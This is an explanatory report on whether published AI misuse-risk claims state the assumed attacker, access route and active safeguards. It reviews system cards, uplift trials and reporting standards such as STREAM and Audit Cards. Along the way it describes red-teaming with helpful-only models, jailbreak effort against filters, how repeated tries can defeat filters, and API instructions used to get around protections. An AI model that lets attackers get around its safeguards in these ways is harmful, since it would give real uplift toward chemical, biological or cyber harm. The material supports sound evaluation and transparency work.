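# How often published AI misuse-risk claims state the threat actor, access and safeguard conditions

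## What must a statement about AI misuse risk say before a reader can judge it?

Misuse-risk claims are published statements about how far a given AI model could help a person cause serious harm on purpose. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers make these claims in safety reports, release announcements, test reports and ratings. Most concern chemical, biological or cyber attacks. One claim might be that a model gives novices significant help with a known weapon, and another that the same model poses a low risk. To judge either claim, a reader needs to know who the assumed attacker is (the threat actor), how that attacker reaches the model (the access route), and which protections were running when the testers got their result (the active safeguards).

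### System cards, uplift, thresholds and helpful-only models

The first place to look for these conditions is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. Some developers call it a model card or model report. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published by the US company Anthropic, is more than 200 pages long and covers weapons-related tests, cyber tests, refusals and other topics, including organic chemistry benchmarks. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report on all its models together, so its reasoning about one model can be split between two documents.

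Many of the tests try to measure uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The direct way to measure it is to compare two groups in a trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes such a trial, run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

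Uplift is measured against a baseline, so it changes when the baseline changes. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, reports that OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and that Anthropic's used the online resources of 2023. Fixing the year stops the baseline from rising as ordinary tools improve, but it also makes the baseline a poorer match for what an attacker can use today. Uplift also depends on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no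 significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multi-stage procedure. A claim about "uplift" could refer to either writing a protocol or carrying one out.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. The Frontier Model Forum found that the biological thresholds of six member companies all had the same basic test, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. The companies describe this uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but there is no agreement on how much uplift any of these words means. Anthropic has two such thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy existing chemical or biological weapons. It reaches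 CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Each threshold therefore specifies a type of attacker, and a statement that a model is below the threshold applies only to that type.

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version that does not refuse. Developers train ordinary models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a question about pathogens scores low even if it could have answered. A helpful-only model complies with all requests, including harmful ones, and *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* lists dangerous-capability testing as a legitimate use of such models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to test this way, with a version that has a negligible rate of safety refusals,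 the highest system settings and the best available supporting software. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. OpenAI treats any one result as a lower bound because prompting and tools keep improving.

Testing a helpful-only model has its own flaws. Anthropic observed that its helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also suspects that the model's tendency to give over-optimistic plans may be stronger in the helpful-only version, so removing refusals may also change other behavior.

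### The three conditions

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that evaluation results cannot be reliably interpreted unless the evaluator specifies the attacker. In Zhang's taxonomy, a full description covers six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Few developers give all six. Zhang collected the wording that twelve developers use in their safety policies. The clearest example is a cyber threshold from the start-up Magic, which describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. The term "well-resourced" on its own is a borderline case, because it rules out a teenager working alone but could mean a criminal gang or a national laboratory. Cohere, NAVER and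 Nvidia described no attacker at all for either weapons or cyber misuse.

Access ranges from a public app, through a programming interface (API) and programmes for vetted users, to the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model itself. The biggest difference is whether outsiders can download the weights. Until they can, as Zhang points out, the developer can update filters, monitor usage and cut off accounts. Afterwards it can do none of these things, and anyone can modify the copy and pass it on. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is open to general users, while direct access to Mythos 5.1 is only for vetted people and organisations. An older Anthropic threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reprints, is less clear about access. Its hypothetical attacker has funding, up to a year to work, no initial specialised expertise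 and "full model access", which could mean possession of the weights, an unfiltered interface or just an ordinary paid account.

Active safeguards include trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring. Their status is clear in the human-run biology and chemistry tests of Mythos 5.1, where participants generally used a helpful-only snapshot with its harmlessness safeguards removed. It is less clear for the version of Mythos 5.1 that customers get. In the card's summary, Anthropic describes that version as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but ten pages later it describes it as a model that "has no safeguards". Readers have to infer that the second phrase is probably shorthand for a model without the extra biology and cyber filters.

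Safeguards also change after release, so this condition needs a date. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Many of the removed blocks had fallen on harmless questions, so the cut doesn't mean that 85% of the protection disappeared. Still, "with safeguards on" described a different product in August than at launch.

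### The tester's access and the attacker's access

Evaluator access is the version of a model and the tools that its testers could use, and it often differs from anything an attacker could get. The Mythos 5.1 testers had the helpful-only snapshot with extended thinking, web search and research tools, while the public gets Fable 5.1, with refusals and filters. A report should state both kinds of access, because a reader can't infer one from the other. From "We tested a version without refusals" alone, a reader can tell how hard the testers looked, but not whether the claim is about an app user, a vetted scientist or a thief who has copied the weights.

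OpenAI's framework sensibly calls for tests that match the access the developer expects attackers to have. If the developer plans to release the model's weights, its testers should also try fine-tuning, further training that can remove refusals or add skills.

Readers can also confuse what a model can do with how risky the deployed product is. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in the same passage judges catastrophic risk in that category to be low but not negligible. The first judgement is about the model's ability. The second also accounts for the filters, access controls, rapid-response measures and security against weight theft that Anthropic has put around the model. Quoted separately, the two judgements could seem to contradict each other. The distinction matters more now that developers base much of their case that risk is low on safeguards, and less of it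 on a model's inability to help.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a novice who attempts some harmful task succeeds 2% of the time with internet search and 6% of the time with an unguarded model. The model adds four percentage points and triples the success rate. Now put the model behind filters that stop 95% of attempts to get its help, and suppose that a blocked user falls back on internet search. Only 5% of attempts receive the extra four points:

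2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.2%

One developer could report that a model triples a novice's chance of success compared with search, and another that it raises that chance by a tenth. Both would be right about the same model if the first tested it without safeguards and the second with filters that stop 95% of attempts. If *b* is the success rate with search, *m* the rate with the unguarded model and *f* the share of attempts that the filters stop, the success rate with the filtered model is *b* + (1 − *f*)(*m* − *b*).

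| Invented case | Search only | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, no safeguards | 2% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Novice, filters stop 95% of attempts | 2% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| Novice, same filters, 20 independent tries | 2% | 4.6% | 2.3 |
| Novice with the weights and no refusals | 2% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Expert, no safeguards | 40% | 44% | 1.1 |
| Expert, filters stop 95% of attempts | 40% | 40.2% | about 1.0 |

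The figure in the third row depends heavily on what "attempt" means. If the novice can try the filters twenty times, each try has an independent 5% chance of success, and one success unlocks the model's full help, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which restores most of the uplift. Real tries are not independent and a developer may close the account after the third, so 64% is on the high side, but the description should still include how persistent the attacker is. Zhang raises the same problem for capability tests, where the decision to count one success in five runs, or one in a hundred, as solving the task depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

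The filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect somebody who has the weights. The copy still contains the trained refusals. Removing them takes skill, and Zhang places direct manipulation of weights at the fourth of five levels of technical sophistication. A novice would therefore need a copy that someone else had already altered, and such copies can circulate when weights are openly released. The ratio is then three again.

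The expert gains the same four points as the novice but starts much higher, so the expert's ratio is 1.1 even without safeguards. A ratio of 1.1 given without further detail could therefore describe either a novice using a well-guarded model or an expert using an unguarded one. The number of attackers also matters, because four extra points would mean forty more successes among a thousand novices but less than one among ten experts.

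### A published claim that gives its conditions

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial language models on chemical and biological misuse. They describe their attacker before giving detailed results. The attacker has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, can query a commercial API repeatedly, including in long conversations, and has no laboratory. Jin, Zhang and colleagues define dangerous capability as a model's ability to move this attacker along a path to misuse. Their definition leaves out realised harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and any filtering of the output. A reader can see from the description of the attacker that the results do not cover a state weapons programme or a person who has downloaded the weights.

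The safeguards condition takes more care because it changes from one score to the next. The defence score measures how well a model holds out over five rounds of increasingly insistent requests. Jin and colleagues counted empty replies from the service as refusals, and they note that the score therefore measures the deployed service, including the filter at the API gateway, rather than the model's weights. For one model, empty replies made up 78.6% of turns. The phrase "excludes output filtering" in the definition therefore does not apply to the main defence score, although the study also gives versions of the score that separate the filter from the model.

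The testers also drew their prompts from expert-curated question sets and an automated series of escalating requests, which a lone non-expert attacker would be unlikely to have. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as a conservative bound on the uplift for a non-expert who has that kind of help.

### Three marks for reading a claim

Each of the three conditions is marked *stated* if the document gives it explicitly, *partly stated* if a reader can only infer it, and *not stated* if a reader does not find it. *Not stated* describes only the document, since the developer may have settled the condition internally or published it elsewhere. The marks cover reporting rather than quality, so a poor test can be marked *stated* on all three conditions. The existing reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks also covers reporting rather than quality.

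A condition counts as stated if it appears anywhere in the same document as the claim and the reader can tell that it applies to that claim. Requiring both in the same sentence would fail nearly every summary paragraph. The connection must be clear because otherwise a document could pass just by mentioning every kind of attacker somewhere.

The Mythos 5.1 card states near the start that evaluations come from the final versions of the two models unless otherwise specified, which would normally be enough to identify the version behind every later score. The summary of the weapons findings repeats that all the evaluations in that section used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, however, Anthropic explains that refusals had lowered results in red teaming (experts probing the model as an attacker would), uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests, so "several scores" come from the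 earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic adds that participants in the expert red teaming generally used that snapshot, so the safeguards condition for that evaluation is *stated*. For the two long virology tasks, where the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a notable-capability mark of 0.80, the paragraph with the results does not name the version. Those results may or may not be among the "several scores", so the condition is *partly stated*.

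## How often have systematic reviews found the conditions stated?

No known review has counted how often misuse-risk claims state the attacker, the access route and the active safeguards together. Two reviews from 2025 come closest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' system cards with a checklist that covers the attacker and the safeguards but not the attacker's access route. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scores 20 evaluation reports on how well they explain the setting of their tests. Only 7 of the 20 gave any information about the testers' access, and this figure doesn't show how often reports explain how an attacker would reach the model.

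Other counts cover more models in less depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models, partly on whether it covers weapons and cyber risks at all. The position paper *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) manually checked whether the cards for 14 image and video generators report any tests related to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

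| Review | Documents | Attacker | Attacker's access route | Active safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | 3 system cards, spring 2025 | Scored, within the threat model | Not scored | Scored, in two criteria |
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 evaluation reports, 2023 to 2025 | Mixed with other assumptions | Not scored | Mixed with the testers' access |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Public documents on 50 models | Not scored | Only as the forms in which the developer distributes the model | Only as general topics, such as refusals and risk mitigation |
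| *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* | Public cards of 14 image and video generators | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

### The STREAM standard

The checklist Reed and colleagues used is STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies only to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method.

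STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Three are about the test's relevance to a threat, nine about how the testers built and graded it, three about elicitation, three about the model's results, five about the human or other baseline, and five about interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version, a full point for meeting the fuller version, and nothing if it misses any part of the minimum.

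STREAM scores only what is in the system card itself, so a card gets no credit if the developer describes the attackers it considers only in a separate safety policy. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, and they point out that developers can save time by copying the description into the card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that OpenAI, for example, has committed to maintaining a threat model for each category of risk it tracks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves these threat models, and no third party validates them. A developer whose card gets a low STREAM score may therefore still have a detailed threat model.

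Three of the 28 criteria bear on the conditions that a reader needs.

**Criterion 1(i)** covers the threat actor. At minimum, the report must name the capability each evaluation measures and the threat model it informs. It must describe the threat model by giving the type of actor, the "misuse vector" and the AI capabilities that would help the actor. A footnote's examples of misuse vectors are known as opposed to novel pathogens, and viruses as opposed to bacteria, so the term does not cover how an attacker gets access to the model. One description can serve a whole card if a reader can reasonably infer which evaluations it applies to. For the full point, the report must make that link explicit, briefly justify the test as a measure of the capability, and note any major limits on the test's relevance to the threat.

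McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text to illustrate good reporting. Their sample threat model for this criterion describes a small group of novices with at most an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject and about $15,000 in resources. The group wants to make one of the biological agents that the US government regulates most strictly. According to the sample text, specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so it would be worrying if a model gave them usable, PhD-level advice on technique. In a separate passage, meant to appear beside the results, McCaslin and colleagues link a particular virology benchmark to this threat model and acknowledge that the benchmark includes no pathogens that anyone has used as a weapon.

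This is much more informative than "novices" or "malicious actors", because a reader can object that $15,000 is too little, or that a group with one trained microbiologist would be more dangerous. Of the six attributes in Zhang's taxonomy, the sample covers prior knowledge, organisation and money, but omits time and skill with AI systems. It covers equipment only to the extent that $15,000 would buy some. The minimum is also far looser than the sample, since it requires only a "type of actor", which a card might give in a word or two.

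**Criterion 3(i)** requires the report to say which versions of the model the testers used, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had the full set of protections planned for release or a reduced set. The report can describe the versions once, but it must label each evaluation with the version used. If the testers used only earlier or alternative versions, a full point also requires some estimate of how those versions' abilities differ from the released model's, though a brief description in words is enough.

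The two long virology results in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card, which appear without a version name, would probably miss the minimum for 3(i).

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. In the system card for OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological evaluations. Fine-tuning the other version to comply with every request may have weakened it. Readers who know only that the testers removed the safeguards therefore can't assume that the score is the highest the model could reach.

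**Criterion 3(ii)** requires the report, at minimum, to list the safeguards active in each evaluation, such as safety training, content filters or unlearning (training meant to remove dangerous knowledge). It must also say whether the testers tried to get around them, or whether they tested misuse only on a model with weakened safeguards. A full point requires some account of how hard they tried, or a reason for not trying. If refusals affected the results, the report should disclose how much.

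The sample text for 3(ii) lists three safeguards and the number of methods used against them, including 47 jailbreaking techniques. An internal team developed these and other methods over six weeks and 240 person-hours, then spent another 12 hours on workarounds for one evaluation with many refusals. These details are invented, but reporting the hours would be useful in a real card. A claim that filters stopped every harmful request is weaker evidence if testers spent an afternoon trying to get past them than if they spent six weeks. Readers could also compare the testers' effort with that of the assumed attacker, who may have far more or far less time.

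### No criterion for the attacker's access route

A card could meet all 28 STREAM criteria without stating whether the attacker uses a public app, an API, a vetted account or a downloaded copy of the weights. The closest criteria concern the test. Criterion 3(i) identifies the tested version, 3(iii) covers the prompts and tools the testers gave it, and 4(iii) covers repeat runs under other conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. The sample threat model about the novices doesn't state the attacker's access either, although McCaslin and colleagues offer it as exemplary reporting.

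Leaving out the access route can reasonably be defended. A benchmark measures how well a model answers a set of questions, and the same model with the same safeguards and settings will answer them equally well whether it is used through an app or run from a hard drive. On this view, the access route matters only later, when a developer uses a capability score to judge risk.

But STREAM also covers that later step. Criterion 6(i) requires a report to state its overall conclusions about the model's capabilities or risk level and connect them with the evidence. A developer could earn full credit there for explaining why a model poses low risk, without mentioning that the explanation depends on nobody having the weights. McCaslin and colleagues clearly consider access relevant, since they stress that reporting is especially important for open-weight models, whose release is often irreversible.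 Adding the access route to what a threat model must include under 1(i) would fix most of this omission.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers released these cards between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, so they could not have written them to fit it.

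For most evaluations, two analysts separately scored every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then settled disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Because time was short, only one analyst initially scored the Gemini card, but all three discussed it before agreeing on the final scores. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. As STREAM allows, they gave developers credit for information withheld as sensitive if an outside party had vouched for it.

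Their main result is that 16 of 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one card, and 8 of those 16 were met fully by at least one card. No card met the other seven, even partly. The total is 23 rather than 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives. A test is graded by people or by a model, and it either has a human baseline or lacks one, so no more than 23 criteria would normally apply to the same test.

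The figure of 16 is for a composite that Reed and colleagues call "Best Current Practice", which takes the best result on each criterion from any evaluation in any of the three cards. It is easy to misread as a score for a typical card. For example, all three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. The composite gets credit for both, although no single card reported both for that test.

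Individual evaluations did considerably worse:

| Card | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version (the card's best) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Four LAB-Bench question sets (the card's best) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test and a weapons-knowledge test (joint best) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

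Even these shares are generous, because they count a half-met criterion as met. The best evaluation in the o3 card met 11 criteria at least partly, and no evaluation fully met more than eight. The best o3 evaluation therefore earned between 5.5 and 9.5 points out of 20 on STREAM's own scale.

None of these totals gives a rate for the three conditions. The text of the comparison has no scores for criteria 1(i), 3(i) or 3(ii), and they can't be worked out from the totals. Reed and colleagues put the scores for individual criteria in a colour-coded chart and in a spreadsheet filed with the paper. The totals don't show whether any card met these three criteria either. Every card failed seven criteria, and the text names three of them, which are example questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The criteria for the three conditions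 could be among the four it doesn't name.

STREAM's requirement for an example question is criterion 1(iii). Reed and colleagues add to the confusion by using that number in one place but calling it 1(ii) in their summary and 1(i) in their discussion. Someone searching the paper for "1.i" could conclude that no card described its threat model, when the passage is about example questions.

The paper's three case studies show more clearly how an omission can affect a claim. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. It had used a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but the card did not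 explain how the easier format could affect the result. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini did better than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. The remaining case, in the Claude Opus 4 card, is a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of making them. Without an example question, a reader can't tell whether a high score means that the model recalled facts or that it could plan.

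Reed and colleagues deliberately chose developers that were already among the most open. A card had to come from a company that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk, and it had to contain enough information to compare with STREAM. Some companies had published no card for their leading model, or too little about these tests. An average across the industry would almost certainly have been lower. Reed and colleagues also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, and newer models have come out since the review. Anthropic, for one, has moved from Claude 4 to the Mythos 5.1 generation. The results therefore give a fair picture of good practice in spring 2025, but they are a poor basis for estimating percentages for 2026.

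The restriction to benchmarks may matter even more for the attacker condition. Zhang describes three main ways of testing for misuse (automated tests, expert red teaming and human uplift trials) and argues that each makes different assumptions about the attacker. In an automated benchmark nobody plays the attacker, so the developer has to explain in the card whom the result is about. In an uplift trial the participants stand in for the attacker, so a developer that reports who they were has already given much of the threat actor description. Reed and colleagues left out uplift trials and red teaming because STREAM does not yet cover them. Developers may therefore describe attackers better in their cards than a benchmark-only comparison would suggest. The comparison also does not cover cyber tests, where the pattern could be different again.

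All three reviewers also helped write STREAM, so they know the rubric well but weren't independent of it. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently.

### The Audit Cards survey

Staufer and colleagues used a larger sample of reports and a coarser scale. They reviewed 25 earlier papers on AI evaluation and drew up a template for an "audit card", a structured account of how a test came about. The template has three general principles (justifications, assumptions and limitations) and six features: who the testers were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, what conflicts of interest they had, and what review the test received. The team then scored twenty reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. Thirteen of the reports came from developers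 and seven from government institutes and independent testers.

The item on access and resources averaged 0.35 out of 2. Of the 20 reports, seven scored 1 and the other thirteen scored 0. Only the item on integrity, which covers conflicts of interest and how the organisers chose and paid the testers, scored lower, at 0.15. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had evaluated and 1.30 on limitations.

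The scores show how different testers' access is from attackers' access. Eight of the twenty documents describe models with downloadable weights, from Mistral, Cohere, Meta, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma line, and all eight scored zero on access. Attackers' access to those models is clear, since anyone can download them, but the documents left out the testers' working conditions, including their computing budget and time. Of the other twelve documents, on models that were mostly available only through the developer's own services, seven gave at least minimal information on access.

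The access item also covers part of the safeguards condition. The template's description of access includes whether testers had the system with or without its safeguards, along with its internal details, documentation, computing power, time and funding. A report that stated only how much time the testers had could presumably earn a 1. The score of 0.35 therefore doesn't measure how often reports stated which safeguards were active, although a zero suggests that a reader would have struggled to find this information.

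*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a framework for describing testers' access, on the premise that no common one existed. It separates access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed, and defines three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. If testers adopted the framework, a future survey could score evaluator access much more precisely, but it would still need to record the attacker's route to the model separately.

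The attacker condition falls mostly under "assumptions", which 12 of the 20 reports addressed, all with a score of 1. (The printed average for this column is 0.56, but the individual scores average 0.60.) Staufer and colleagues include threat models under assumptions, along with ideas about what counts as good performance and how a test relates to the real world, so a report could score 1 without mentioning an attacker. Conversely, more than 12 reports may have described one, because the detailed checklist also lists threat models under "what is evaluated", and all 20 scored at least 1 on that item.

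Another difficulty is that several of the twenty documents, including the Mistral and DeepSeek papers, are mainly technical accounts of how a company built a model. A paper that makes no serious claim about misuse has no conditions to state, but it still lowers the averages. The sample relevant to misuse-risk claims is therefore smaller than twenty. It is also old, as the latest document dates from February 2025.

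Staufer and colleagues found a plausible reason for the low access scores. Of the 21 regulations, standards and company policies they checked, only two, the EU's rules and the *International AI Safety Report*, required or recommended disclosure of testers' access and resources. None of the six company policies did. One interviewee, who builds evaluations at an AI lab, said details about the testers are also left out because teams run short of time or believe the technical description is enough to show the quality of the work.

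### Larger and newer counts

Mamirov and colleagues automated a much larger count. Their system searches the web for public documents about a model, including system cards, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the information on each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk together count for 5% of the total score, and cyber risk counts for another 5%.

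By this measure, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reach about 80%, while most providers fall below 60%. Anthropic publishes something on most of the topics a reader would want, but even its best-documented evaluation met only 11 of 23 criteria in the STREAM comparison. The two reviews covered different models and used different rubrics, so neither figure corrects the other. Together they show how much the result depends on what is being measured. A long, specific section on biological tests could be rated "detailed" without identifying an attacker.

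The automated scores warrant some caution for other reasons. Mamirov and colleagues say that their framework has 23 subsections, but their published table lists 36. They also accept evidence from anywhere on the web, nearly the opposite of STREAM's single-document rule, so a model can get credit for information missing from its system card.

They also examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These cards and the documents for five leading models used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Searching for a heading such as "threat model" will therefore miss some stated conditions, so a reviewer has to read the whole document before recording a condition as *not stated*. About 65% of the Hugging Face cards included some information on safety evaluation, though it was often superficial.

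*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) takes a similar topic-by-topic approach. Several of its 30 indicators about the model cover risk, including whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds, the outside parties that tested the model, the protections added after training and the effect of those protections. The last two come fairly close to the safeguards condition, but they describe the product in general, so a developer could disclose every protection and still not say which ones were on during a given test. Watchdog ratings such as Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assess whole companies, so they don't supply a count of claims either.

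The 2026 audits found more basic gaps. In the review of 14 image and video generators, only OpenAI's Sora models had cards with dedicated sections on child safety and CSAM. Several popular products, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card at all. The reviewers warn that products without documentation may still have safeguards, but these products have no document in which to look for the assumed attacker.

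*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports how often safety-related keywords appear in the cards of downloadable models. The frequency depended more on which company had made the model than on the model's popularity or technical features. Cards from Meta and Google had more of these keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had fewer. Many safety sections consisted of general disclaimers, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", with no test protocol and no account of the conditions under which an attacker could make its safety training fail. Such a disclaimer would add to the keyword count without giving any information about the safeguards condition. This is a weakness in open-weight cards because the access route is obvious and the main open question is how well the trained refusals hold up once someone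 has the weights.

Higher counts would not necessarily mean better tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for combining evaluation records in one format, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of quality when it measures only documentation. The same applies to a STREAM score.

Low counts can mislead too, because some omissions are deliberate. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that developers share "fully specified threat models" only within trusted networks, and puts a study's participant profile, the models tested and the main findings in the public tier. A developer that follows this guidance could publish a card with only a brief description of its attacker and keep a much longer one unpublished. The brief description could still meet the minimum for STREAM's criterion 1(i), which requires the type of actor but not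 a full attack scenario. The guidance gives developers a reason to omit the details of an attack, but little reason to omit whether the attacker is a novice or a state programme.

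## What did system cards state from 2023 to early 2025?

Between 2023 and early 2025, developers typically claimed that a model did not yet have some dangerous ability, or had too little of it to matter. Five prominent documents from those years describe some kind of attacker, and three make clear whether the model's refusals were on during testing. None of the five explicitly ties its claim to a form of access to the model.

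The earliest of the five documents is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study rather than a system card, followed in January 2024. Anthropic published *The Claude 3 Model Family* in March 2024, and Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that July. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a joint card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The five documents omit most cards of the period, including the one for OpenAI's o1, so the marks below can't give a rate for the industry. Each mark applies to the document's main claims about chemical and biological weapons.

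| Document | Threat actor | Access route | Active safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 card | Stated: people without "formal scientific training" | Partly stated: "access to GPT-4" | Partly stated: "often refer to the behavior of GPT-4-early" |
| OpenAI, January 2024 study | Stated: "biology experts with PhDs", and students | Partly stated: "versions of GPT-4 available to the public" | Stated: "without refusals" for the experts |
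| Anthropic, Claude 3 card | Stated: "Sub-expert-level individuals" | Partly stated: "consumer offerings" | Stated: "lower-refusal version" |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Stated: "two low-skill actors", or two with moderate skill | Partly stated: "release of Llama 3 models" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini card | Stated: "experts" and "novices" | Partly stated: "in the API" | Stated: "helpful-only" and launch versions |

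### Attackers, access and refusals in the five documents

Most descriptions of the attacker are short. OpenAI judged that GPT-4's information would be most useful to "individuals and non-state actors who do not have access to formal scientific training". That excludes a state laboratory but covers both a lone teenager and a well-funded extremist group. OpenAI drew this description from the test results rather than using it to design the tests. The red teamers were specialists chosen for their research or industry experience, so they were judging what would help people without their training.

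Anthropic included the attacker's skill level in a warning threshold for Claude 3. The model would cross the threshold if it made "sub-expert-level individuals" more than 25% more accurate on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons than they were with Google alone. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part in its trial or what they already knew, so a reader can't check whether they were sub-experts. It's also unclear whether the 25% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the Google group answered 40% of the questions correctly (an invented figure), the threshold would be a score of 50% on the first reading and 65% on the second.

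Meta gave more detail. Its participants spent six hours in pairs planning a fictitious attack. Low-skill pairs had no formal training, and moderate-skill pairs had some training and practical experience in science or operations. OpenAI's claim about o3 depends on the attacker's expertise. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI considered this risk limited because experts already know a great deal. Several tests also suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices".

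All five documents are vaguer about access. OpenAI wrote that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own for someone to obtain a weapon, but did not say what kind of access it meant. A reader can infer that it meant an ordinary customer's access from other parts of the system card, which name ChatGPT as the main way of using the model directly, describe OpenAI's monitoring of API traffic and exclude custom fine-tuning from the card's scope. Anthropic listed the apps and cloud services that would offer Claude 3, but in the introduction, far from the weapons results.

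In the o3 card, OpenAI recognised that API access carries an added risk because developers can attach their own instructions to every prompt, which might let them get around the model's protections. OpenAI trained the models to resist this and tested the result, but it didn't connect that test to its biological findings.

The oldest card, for GPT-4, is the least clear about safeguards. OpenAI described an early version with minimal protections and the launch version, which it had trained further to refuse harmful requests, and wrote that its discussion of risks would "often" refer to the early one. The red teamers used early versions as well as later ones with unfinished protections, and the findings on weapons mostly refer just to "the model". The card doesn't confirm that the more alarming findings came from the early version, though a reader would probably guess so.

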